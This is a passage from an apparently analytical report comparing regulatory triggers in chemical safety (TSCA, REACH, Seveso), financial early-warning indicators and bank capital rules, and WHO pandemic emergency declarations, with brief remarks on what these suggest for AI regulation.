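Congress rewrote much of TSCA in 2016. It deleted the "least burdensome" requirement and required EPA to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule. EPA could no longer consider costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, but it still had to consider them when choosing a response. The changes also let EPA order tests without first writing a rule. EPA still missed deadlines after the reform. Bergeson & Campbell's *GAO Report Finds Workforce Planning Gaps Contributed to EPA's Missed TSCA Deadlines*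 (2023) describes an audit of the agency's performance in that period.

In March 2024, EPA used its new powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos. The Trump administration later dropped a plan to reconsider the ban, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*. Industry groups argued in court that the ban went too far, while a union and several public health groups argued that it did not go far enough.

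On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all of these challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) because none of the challengers had properly shown standing, meaning an injury from the rule that the court could remedy. The ban therefore remains in force, 35 years after the same court struck down its predecessor. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that this is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal, and that asbestos left over from past uses is still unregulated.

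The judges never considered whether EPA had enough evidence. Two months earlier, other judges of the same court had ruled against the agency on that question in a case about methylene chloride, a solvent. They struck down a rule that prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). They also threw out EPA's finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). Ten years after the reform, companies and EPA still cannot be sure how much proof a ban requires.

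### Predicting toxicity from molecular structure

From the start, TSCA allowed EPA to count a lack of data against a new chemical, although a lack of data protected existing chemicals from regulation. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it began manufacturing a new chemical. If EPA had too little information to judge the chemical and thought it might pose an unreasonable risk, it could restrict production until the company supplied data.

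The Act did not require companies to test a new chemical before notifying EPA, and only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. To predict the missing results, EPA staff used computer models to find chemicals with similar molecules for which they already had test data, and assumed that the new chemical would behave like them. GAO reports that about 20 percent of notices received a detailed review. EPA dropped most of the others from review because it predicted low toxicity or little exposure.

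The few measurements of the models' accuracy gave mixed results. In 1993, EPA and the EU compared the predictions with European test data. The models were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment but worse at identifying those that break down readily. A 2001 study by PPG Industries, a manufacturer, found that predictions for polymers were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong in about 25 percent of cases for effects on algae growth.

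That 25 percent does not distinguish false alarms from misses, so it can't be used in the previous section's arithmetic. EPA believed that false alarms were more common, because it had designed the models to be cautious, but it based this on limited studies and had not validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory use. The method also needs a similar, already tested chemical, so it is weakest for truly novel substances, which also have the least other evidence.

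Still, EPA acted far more often on new chemicals than on old ones. By 2005 it had taken some action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted, or about 11 percent. Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, some after EPA said it was planning controls. EPA issued orders requiring workplace precautions or tests for over 1,200 chemicals, and it required companies to notify it again before any significant new use of about 570. These responses were mostly much lighter than a ban, so the comparison with five existing chemicals is not quite fair. But the same agency applied the same law to both groups, and the main difference was how much it had to prove before acting.

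Nobody knows how many of the 3,500 were false alarms. An EPA official told GAO that companies may withdraw a chemical rather than pay for tests when they are unsure of recovering the cost. A harmless and useful chemical could be dropped this way without anyone finding out that it was harmless. Misses are also hard to count, because EPA based its exposure estimates on planned production and uses, and a company could usually change both later without submitting a new notice.

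### REACH: data before sales

REACH makes companies produce much of the evidence that EPA struggled to get. Its trigger is the quantity of a substance that a company makes or imports each year.

| Tonnes a year | What the company must generally supply |
|---|---|
| 1 | A registration with basic data, such as whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria |
| 10 | Also a chemical safety report and short studies of repeated exposure |
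| 100 | Also longer studies of repeated exposure and effects on development before birth |
| 1,000 | Also further studies of reproduction and, in some cases, cancer |

Tonnage is a proxy for how many people might come into contact with a substance, not how toxic it is, so a potent poison made in small amounts gets fewer tests than a mild one made in bulk. Tonnage is useful because a company can look it up before anyone has been hurt. A false alarm also costs much less than a mistaken ban, since it only means testing a substance that turns out to be safe. Even so, GAO reports that toxicity tests can take over a year and that some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

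REACH shifts only part of the burden of proof. To restrict a substance across the EU, the authorities still have to show that its risk is unacceptable, which is slow. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counts 11 restrictions since 2022 and another six in the final stages. That is faster than EPA's five in 29 years, but the two laws differ mainly in who has to produce the data.

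Enforcement is also patchy. Inspectors made 2,603 checks in 29 European countries and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). Of the restricted substances they checked, 16 percent did not comply with the rules. Importers who skip registration can undercut companies that pay for the data, so a forecast trigger that formally applies to everyone may penalise mainly the companies that comply.

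In October 2020 the European Commission promised to revise REACH, partly to fix these problems, but it repeatedly postponed its proposal. The board that reviews the quality of the Commission's proposals rejected a first version in September 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission gave up on a full revision during its current term, saying that companies needed legal certainty. It now plans smaller technical changes, which it can adopt with committees of national officials. Companies that have already paid to comply with a flawed threshold may prefer it to an uncertain replacement. This preference would be a bigger problem for AI rules, because their thresholds are likely to go out of date much faster than a tonnage limit.

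### Seveso and Bhopal

Some chemical rules were direct responses to accidents. In July 1976, a reactor overheated at a plant near the Italian town of Seveso and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. The authorities evacuated hundreds of people, and many animals died. In 1982, the European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive, which required operators of hazardous sites to identify what could go wrong, prepare for emergencies and report major accidents. It also required governments to make sure that people living nearby knew what to do.

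The directive was a response to an incident, but its strictest duties are forecast-triggered, because they apply to sites that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance. Lawmakers used the accident to decide what to forecast. In 2003 they extended the directive to cover more explosives, mining waste and fertiliser, after an explosion at a Dutch fireworks depot and a cyanide spill from a Romanian gold mine in 2000, and an explosion at a French fertiliser plant in 2001. Engineers knew about each of these hazards before the accident that led lawmakers to cover it more fully.

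A warning incident is useful only if someone is required to act on it. Seveso could have served as a warning for the rest of the world, but the directive applied only in Europe. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. A leak of phosgene, another toxic gas, had killed a worker at the same plant in 1981, but the plant went on operating.

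After Bhopal, the US Congress passed a 1986 law requiring companies to tell local officials and the public which hazardous chemicals they held and released. The law also required local emergency plans. Such rules deal mainly with sudden releases from industrial sites, so they would have done little about asbestos in buildings and brakes. Asbestos diseases typically appear decades after exposure, and no single event would trigger a rule. AI harms that build up gradually across millions of users could fail to trigger rules for the same reason.

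### Counting false alarms

In a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner counted four genuine false alarms among 88 alleged ones. They found the 88 by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Most of the cases came from four works by other writers. Hansen and Tickner then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies or, if there were none, against national reviews or journal articles. The list at the end of their chapter sorts the cases as follows.

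| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Radon gas in houses |
| The science was unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Warning labels on saccharin |

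If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from four to 36. One of the critics' main complaints is that regulators impose expensive rules against small risks. The definition leaves this out, although a response to a real risk can still cost more than it saves.

The choice of cases may also make false alarms look rarer than they are. The cases came from critics' lists of supposed false alarms, which included global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. A low share of genuine false alarms among them partly reflects the critics' poor choice of examples.

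The study's setting also matters, because it appeared in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series mostly about dangers that governments had ignored. The European Environment Agency notes that only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action. The first volume's editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner argue openly that regulators worry too little about misses. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

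They suggest that the count is low because regulators in the US and Europe already have to meet demanding requirements before they act, so few weak alarms lead to regulation. If so, a system with a lighter burden of proof could produce many more than four false alarms, which limits what the count can show about AI.

### Precaution and its own risks

Many of these disputes are about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, applied it to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is incomplete as a trigger because it does not specify how much evidence is enough. *Multi-case review of the application of the precautionary principle in European Union* examined 15 laws and court decisions and found the threshold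 for using the principle poorly defined. It also found that EU lawmakers did not consistently follow the Commission's guidance on when to apply the principle, but that courts did so more often, requiring plausible evidence of a hazard.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a precautionary principle strong enough to forbid any action that might cause serious harm would also forbid regulation, because regulation carries risks too. If a government bans a drug until the maker proves it safe, patients may die waiting. He thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks, often the vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook the others.

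Critics make the familiar argument that precaution halted new US nuclear reactors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that money mattered more. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident, power companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. That is good evidence against blaming the accident for the whole decline. Hansen and Tickner also discuss radioactive waste and the cost of nuclear power, but they do not weigh the harm from the fossil fuels that power companies burned instead, which is the kind of omission that worries Sunstein.

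Defenders of precaution reply that regulators can compare the risks on both sides and choose a response that reduces both. US officials did this with bacon. Nitrites in cured meat can form compounds that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978, the government kept nitrites legal but required producers to use less of them and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the cancer-causing compounds.

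Sunstein accepted weaker versions of the principle, which say only that uncertainty does not justify inaction. He also proposed giving special weight to the worst case when nobody can estimate the probability of a potential catastrophe, while still counting the costs and risks of the precautions. Some forecasts about AI describe catastrophes of this kind. The remaining dispute is over how plausible a catastrophe must be before this reasoning applies, and who has to show that it is.

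## Early-warning indicators: what financial regulation shows

Chemical regulators rarely find out how often their predictions were wrong, but economists who try to predict financial crises have kept better records. Dozens of countries have had crises that can be dated at least approximately, and governments publish the relevant statistics every month or quarter. Anyone can count how often an indicator gave a warning and how often a crisis followed. Few forecast triggers outside meteorology have such a long record.

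### The signals method

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a way to predict currency crises, in which a currency plunges or the central bank uses up much of its foreign reserves defending it. The method tracks 15 monthly indicators, such as exports and stock prices. When an indicator crosses its threshold, it signals that a crisis may start within 24 months. The thresholds depend on each country's history. For example, credit growth might give a signal in any month when it is in the top 20 percent of that country's record.

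Kaminsky later combined the indicators into a single index and converted it into a probability of crisis. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how well the index would have worked just before the Asian crisis of 1997, using only pre-crisis data. The table covers 23 countries from May 1995 to December 1996, and an alarm means that the estimated probability of a crisis was above 25 percent.

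| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 months (A) | 52 months (B) |
| No alarm | 91 months (C) | 286 months (D) |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate:

[B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)]

Here the false-alarm rate is 52/338, or 15 percent, and the hit rate is 31/122, or 25 percent, so the ratio is 0.61. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless, because it goes off as often in quiet times as before a crisis. Dividing the odds of a crisis by the ratio gives the odds after an alarm. In this sample, that raises the odds from 122 to 338, or 0.36, to about 0.6, which means an alarm raised the probability of a crisis from 27 to 37 percent. The indicator was better than guessing, but 63 percent of its alarms were false, and three-quarters of the months before a crisis had no alarm.

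A very low ratio can be misleading. When Berg and Pattillo counted only probabilities above 50 percent as alarms, the index produced five hits and one false alarm. The ratio fell to 0.07, but the index missed 96 percent of the months before a crisis. A regulator who minimises the ratio alone will tend to choose a trigger that hardly ever goes off. The ratio leaves out the harm done by a miss, which the cut-off formula includes.

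Berg and Pattillo also recalculated the original ratios for the same countries and years.

| Indicator | Original ratio | Recalculated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, compared with its trend | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Exports | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Stock prices | 0.47 | 1.81 |
| Industrial production | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| Bank deposits | 1.20 | 1.53 |

When Berg and Pattillo retested the 12 indicators that had originally seemed informative, only eight still did. Stock prices went from one of the better indicators to worse than useless. The statistics had been revised slightly, and Berg and Pattillo could not reproduce 14 of the 76 crisis dates.

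The other two models Berg and Pattillo tested predicted the 1997 crises no better than guesswork, although one had seemed to explain most of the pattern of crises in 1994 and 1995. They remark, "We can be confident that future papers will predict past crises." In related work with the same data, they generally got better forecasts from models without thresholds, and found little evidence that crossing a particular threshold was especially significant. The danger doesn't necessarily jump when an indicator crosses a threshold, though a regulator may still need one for a clear rule.

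Forecasting the indicators themselves did not help either. In *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) found that it made the warnings worse for 15 emerging economies between 2011 and 2017.

### The credit gap and the capital buffer

After the 2008 banking crisis, regulators attached a response to one of these indicators, the credit-to-GDP gap, or credit gap. It compares a country's private debt, as a share of GDP, with its long-run trend. If households and companies owe 160 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 10 percentage points. A large gap suggests that lending has grown unsustainably fast.

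The response is the countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III international bank rules. During a credit boom, regulators make banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses when the boom ends. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) explains that if regulators apply the guide mechanically, the buffer is zero while the credit-to-GDP gap is below 2 points and reaches its maximum of 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10.

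Much of the evidence comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared the credit gap with other indicators across 36 countries. They counted an alarm as correct if a banking crisis began within three years.

| Gap that sets off the alarm | Crises caught | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
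|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 89% | 38% | 0.43 |
| 6 points | 75% | 21% | 0.28 |
| 10 points | 67% | 11% | 0.16 |
| 14 points | 42% | 5% | 0.13 |

Drehmann and colleagues looked for the lowest ratio that still caught at least two-thirds of crises. They acknowledge that the two-thirds requirement is a judgment about how many misses are tolerable. By that standard, the credit gap was the best indicator they tested.

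Because the buffer increases gradually, false alarms do less harm than they would under a rule with a single threshold and a single heavy response. At a gap of 2 points, more than a third of quiet periods set off an alarm, but banks need hardly any extra capital. They need the full buffer only at 10 points, where false alarms are much less common.

*Early warning indicators of banking crises*, a later BIS study of 30 crises by Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, found that a threshold of 9 points caught 80 percent of them. The noise-to-signal ratio was 0.26, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 21 percent. As a rule of thumb, a crisis follows about half of alarms, and the study warns readers not to mistake the 80 percent for that share.

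Even odds of a crisis can be enough to justify the buffer. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite estimates that each percentage point of extra capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percent, so the full buffer might cost up to half a percent of GDP. The 2008 crisis cost the harder-hit advanced economies more than 10 percent of GDP over three years. With even odds of a crisis that size, the buffer would be worth its cost if it prevented a tenth of the loss.

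Some of the false alarms were only early. The Dutch credit gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. By then the long boom had raised the trend, so the gap had shrunk even though the debt remained. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the credit gap often gives a signal five to seven years ahead, which counts as an error under a three-year limit. They got better results by combining indicators. When an alarm also required a recent boom in house prices, the credit gap could catch 68 percent of crises with a ratio of 0.21.

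### Objections to the credit gap

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) point out in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* that nobody knows the trend in the ratio at the time. Later data can change the estimate for this year considerably, so a regulator might order a buffer because of a gap that later disappears. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that having the later data wouldn't help much. They recalculated past gaps with it and found that these predicted crises better only when the crisis was less than a year away, which is too late to build up a buffer. This is a good defence of the gap as a predictor, but a bank might still have to raise capital because of a figure that is later revised.

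The gap can also widen because GDP has fallen, in which case the rule would require more capital in a recession. Across 53 countries, the correlation between the gap and economic growth was slightly negative, at -0.08, and close to zero once Drehmann and Tsatsaronis left out crises and periods when the gap was too small to require a buffer. The gap performs less well in emerging economies, where fast growth in lending may be healthy, but that finding is based on no more than 10 crises.

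Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima (2017) studied 34 countries and found indicators with lower noise-to-signal ratios than the credit gap. Their finding is a useful check because Borio, who co-wrote two of the BIS studies that support the credit gap, had earlier helped to develop it.

The credit gap is a poor guide to when regulators should release the buffer. Banks need to use the buffer as soon as a crisis starts, but the gap tends to stay high for another year or two because companies draw on credit they arranged earlier while GDP falls. The extra interest that lenders charge risky borrowers is a faster signal of distress, but Drehmann and colleagues found that relying on it would often have meant releasing the buffer at the wrong time. They conclude that no single indicator works for both building up and releasing the buffer, and that regulators have to use judgment. The Bank of England, for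 example, looks at 18 core indicators.

Using the gap to set buffers may also make it seem a worse predictor, because any crisis the buffers prevent will look like a false alarm. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis would count such a case as a success.

### Machine learning and too few crises

*An Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Systemic Banking Crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) tested several machine-learning models, which combine many indicators, against a logit model, a standard statistical formula for estimating the probability of an event. The data covered advanced economies over 45 years. The machine-learning models often fitted past crises very closely, but the logit model was better at predicting crises that the models had not seen. This held when the researchers changed the definition of a crisis, the set of indicators and the weight they gave to misses.

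Ristolainen (2017) got the opposite result in *Predicting Banking Crises with Artificial Neural Networks*. A neural network trained on earlier crises predicted every crisis in the test set 24 months ahead. However, a high hit rate means little without a low false-alarm rate, and there are few crises to test any model on. The BIS had 30 crises for the credit gap, and in the smaller sample it used to compare indicators, 12 of the 19 crises were part of the 2008 crisis. A flexible model can learn the peculiarities of that one episode. More computing power does not solve this problem, because it does not supply more crises. The problem is worse for forecasts of AI catastrophes, which have no past cases to learn from.

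### Bank capital as a late signal

US bank regulators have another trigger, called prompt corrective action, which Congress introduced in 1991 after a wave of failures among savings banks. It depends on a bank's capital, which is what the owners would have left if the bank paid everything it owed. As capital falls below fixed levels, regulators must take increasingly severe steps, starting with demanding a plan to restore it and possibly ending with closing the bank. Congress wanted to stop regulators from giving failing banks more time in the hope that they would recover.

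The fixed levels limit that kind of delay, but capital is a late signal. It falls when a bank records losses, often on loans it made years earlier. Drehmann and colleagues note that the money banks set aside for bad loans tends to lag behind the banks' distress. In their tests, banks' profits and losses predicted crises worse than any other group of indicators, with noise-to-signal ratios well above 0.7.

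Measures of risk can even fall as a crisis approaches. Drehmann and colleagues applied the previous international rules, Basel II, to a hypothetical set of loans and calculated the capital a bank would have needed each year from 1991. The requirement was lowest just before the crisis began in 2007, because borrowers had rarely looked safer. It then rose rapidly, when capital was hardest to raise.

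A trigger based on capital comes early enough for regulators to close a bank before it runs out of money, so it works as a forecast trigger for the bank's failure. It comes too late to prevent the bad loans, which makes it close to an incident trigger for the bank's losses.

### The size threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter standards on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply the standards to banks with at least $100 billion. In 2019, the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories with different requirements. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the $250 billion threshold, failed in March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and its depositors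 rushed to withdraw their money.

In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew and did too little to make it fix the problems they did find. Finally, it said that a shift in supervisory policy and the way it had carried out the 2018 law had impeded supervision by "reducing standards, increasing complexity, and promoting a less assertive supervisory approach".

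That is a weaker claim than saying the higher threshold caused the failure. According to VOA, the review said that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a response from the US think tank American Action Forum, objected that the review should have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises, not the 2018 reform. Both explanations could be right, because higher rates reduced the value of bonds at every bank, while the rules affected how well prepared each bank was.

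A bank's size mainly indicates how much damage its failure would do. It is a weak guide to how likely the bank is to fail, and it does not measure exposure to interest rates. In *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve's inspector general recommended that supervisors assess forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators. But supervisors had already found some of the bank's weaknesses, so a better indicator would not have been enough unless they had also responded faster.

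### China's circuit breaker

A trigger can also change the behaviour of the people it applies to. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to calm down. China introduced one on January 4, 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall.

On the first day, the market reached the 5 percent limit at about 1:13 p.m., according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Prices plunged again when trading resumed, and the exchanges closed early. According to Inquirer Business' *Circuit breakers in the market* (2016), the same thing happened on January 7, which became the shortest trading day in China's history. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker after four days.

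Investors who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling can bring it on. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, call this the "magnet effect". In their model, prices become much more volatile as the market approaches the limit that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely. Their data support this prediction. Even so, a circuit breaker in the model can leave investors better or worse off overall.

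Researchers disagree about whether this happened in China. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two limits. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets*, examined more than 30 million observations from individual stocks, but these cover only four halts on two days. The circuit breaker probably hastened the falls, but nobody has shown by how much, and prices might have fallen as far without it.

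Critics mostly blamed the design of the circuit breakers. The limits were low for such a volatile market and only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors could expect the second at any moment. The Herald's *China must not blame circuit breakers* quotes a former US regulator, Bart Chilton, who worried that China had "gone from one extreme to another" by removing the protection. AI developers who expected a halt at a known threshold could react like those investors and hurry to finish their training runs first.

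### Laws made in a crisis

Dodd-Frank was a response to the 2008 crisis, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was a response to accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Legal scholars disagree about whether legislatures should make laws this way.

Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* argues against legislating during a crisis, when legislators feel they must act before anyone understands what went wrong. They adopt ready-made proposals, leave the hard questions to agencies and rarely repeal the results. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* calls this a "one-way regulatory ratchet". Romano proposes sunset provisions, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Legislators then have to reconsider the law when they know more, which The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013)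 describes as a second chance to "get it right".

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that reform may be possible only after a crisis. In normal times, banks lobby hard against regulation, while the public, which would benefit from it, pays little attention. A crisis briefly reverses this, but then the public loses interest and the industry gets agencies and legislators to weaken the rules. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traces it back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720.

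Sarbanes-Oxley fits each theory in part. It made executives certify their companies' accounts and required outside auditors to check the companies' financial controls. Congress exempted small companies from the auditors' check in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, and in 2012 it gave many newly listed companies up to five years before the check applied. The main duties on large companies survived both changes. Congress therefore weakened the law where the burden was heaviest relative to a company's size, which could mean either that lobbying worked or that Congress was correcting a mistake.

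Dodd-Frank is better evidence for Romano's claim that crisis laws are badly made. The Act requires companies to disclose whether their products contain certain "conflict minerals" from war zones in central Africa. This requirement had nothing to do with the crisis, a criticism made in Fortune's *What Dodd-Frank left unfinished in financial reform* (2015). Congress also left the country's fragmented system of financial regulators largely as it was. According to The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, agencies missed many of the Act's deadlines, including the one for the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit.

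Romano also points to the length of Dodd-Frank, which has 848 pages, compared with 66 for Sarbanes-Oxley and 37 for the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933. But Glass-Steagall responded to an even worse banking crisis, so a crisis alone does not explain Dodd-Frank's length. A fairer test would compare crisis laws with other laws, as Romano sets out to do in a 2025 draft, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. Romano finds that Congress passes important crisis-driven banking laws in a distinctive political environment.

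Dodd-Frank's history after 2010 fits Coffee's theory better. Under a strict one-way ratchet, Congress could not have raised the threshold for stricter supervision fivefold within eight years. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, analysts quoted by VOA expected regulation to tighten again, as his theory predicts. However, Coffee observed in 2018 that Europe did not seem to be going through the same cycle, so Dodd-Frank's erosion may have more to do with American politics than with crisis laws in general.

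Romano's theory supports expiry dates because they let legislators correct mistakes, but Coffee's theory implies that they give the industry a scheduled opportunity to block a law's renewal after the public has stopped paying attention. Writing an incident trigger in advance would avoid the rushed drafting that worries Romano, but legislators would have to set its threshold in normal times, when Coffee expects the industry to have the most influence.

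## Emergency declarations: what pandemic preparedness shows

Governments have already written the main international triggers for disease outbreaks, but officials still have to decide whether an outbreak meets them, often within days and on poor evidence. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) makes that decision. The World Bank tried to avoid such judgments by selling bonds that paid out when an outbreak passed fixed numerical thresholds.

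### From a first case to an international emergency

According to WHO, governments must notify it immediately of even a single case of any of four diseases, whatever the circumstances: smallpox, wild polio, SARS and human flu of a new subtype. One patient does little harm to other countries, but a case of smallpox, for instance, would mean something had gone badly wrong, because the disease no longer exists in nature.

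For other outbreaks, including Ebola, cholera and illnesses that nobody has identified, officials use a flowchart that WHO calls the decision instrument. It has four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to at least two of the questions must generally notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. With fewer, officials reassess when they know more. The first two questions are about what has already happened and the last two are about what may happen next, so the instrument combines observation with forecasting.

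A government has a reason not to report an outbreak if it expects other countries to respond by closing their borders. WHO can therefore also follow up reports from other sources by asking the government about them, and the government has 24 hours to reply.

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. If the director-general thinks an outbreak may qualify, WHO consults the affected country and convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts. That country should nominate at least one of the experts. The committee advises, but the director-general decides. A declaration is an incident trigger for an outbreak but a forecast trigger for a pandemic, much as the vegetation check in Chad was an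 incident trigger for drought and a forecast trigger for hunger. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states* (2024) counts seven such declarations by early 2024.

When WHO declares an emergency, it issues temporary recommendations, which are not legally binding and expire after three months unless WHO renews them. Governments that go further than WHO advises and ban travel or trade do more harm, mainly to the country that reported the outbreak.

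### The pandemic emergency

In 2024, WHO's member states added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect on September 19, 2025. It applies to an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions. The first three are that the disease has spread widely, is exceeding the capacity of health systems, and is causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of any of these is enough to meet that condition. The fourth is that the emergency requires rapid international action by whole governments. The director-general can therefore declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up, but the Regulations do not define "high risk" as a probability.

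Member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", which would have covered events that were not yet international emergencies. They added a level above the existing threshold but none below it, where an early warning would be most useful. Wildlife managers, by contrast, use yellow-light thresholds that are crossed before the main threshold.

Amendments to the Regulations bind every member state that does not reject them in time. Eleven states rejected this set: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, calls the rejections misguided and attributes them mainly to concerns about sovereignty. That explanation fits the US and a few others, but seven of the eleven said they needed parliamentary approval first. It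 is unclear what a WHO declaration of a pandemic emergency would mean for a state that had not accepted the new level.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, relies on the same declarations. WHO's members adopted it on May 20, 2025, but countries cannot sign it until negotiators finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and it cannot take effect until 60 of them have ratified it. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in exchange for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

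The annex missed its first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. After two weeks of talks in November 2026, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

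One of the open points is a forecast trigger. The duty to share would apply to a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the draft definition, which covers any pathogen that could keep spreading among people and cause a pandemic emergency. In September, negotiators were still discussing how to assess that risk, whether to add a list of examples, and whether to leave out influenza. A list would be easier to apply, but it would not contain a virus nobody had seen before.

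### Four decisions

Officials have to decide whether to declare an emergency before they know how an outbreak will end, and critics judge the decision afterwards. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was good, so the table separates what officials knew at the time from what happened later.

| Outbreak | Decision | Evidence at the time | Cost of the response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
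| Swine flu, 1976 | March 24: President Ford announces vaccination for all Americans | A new strain at one army base, where a soldier had died | $135 million, plus about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated | No pandemic |
| H1N1 flu, 2009 | April 25: WHO declares an emergency | More than 850 pneumonia cases in Mexico City, with 59 deaths, and a few flu cases in the US | About £1.2 billion in the UK alone | A pandemic, but milder than feared |
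| Ebola, 2014 | August 8: WHO declares an emergency, over four months after Guinea's notification | 1,711 cases and 932 deaths in West Africa | More than $3.6 billion from donors by the end of 2015 | Over 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths |
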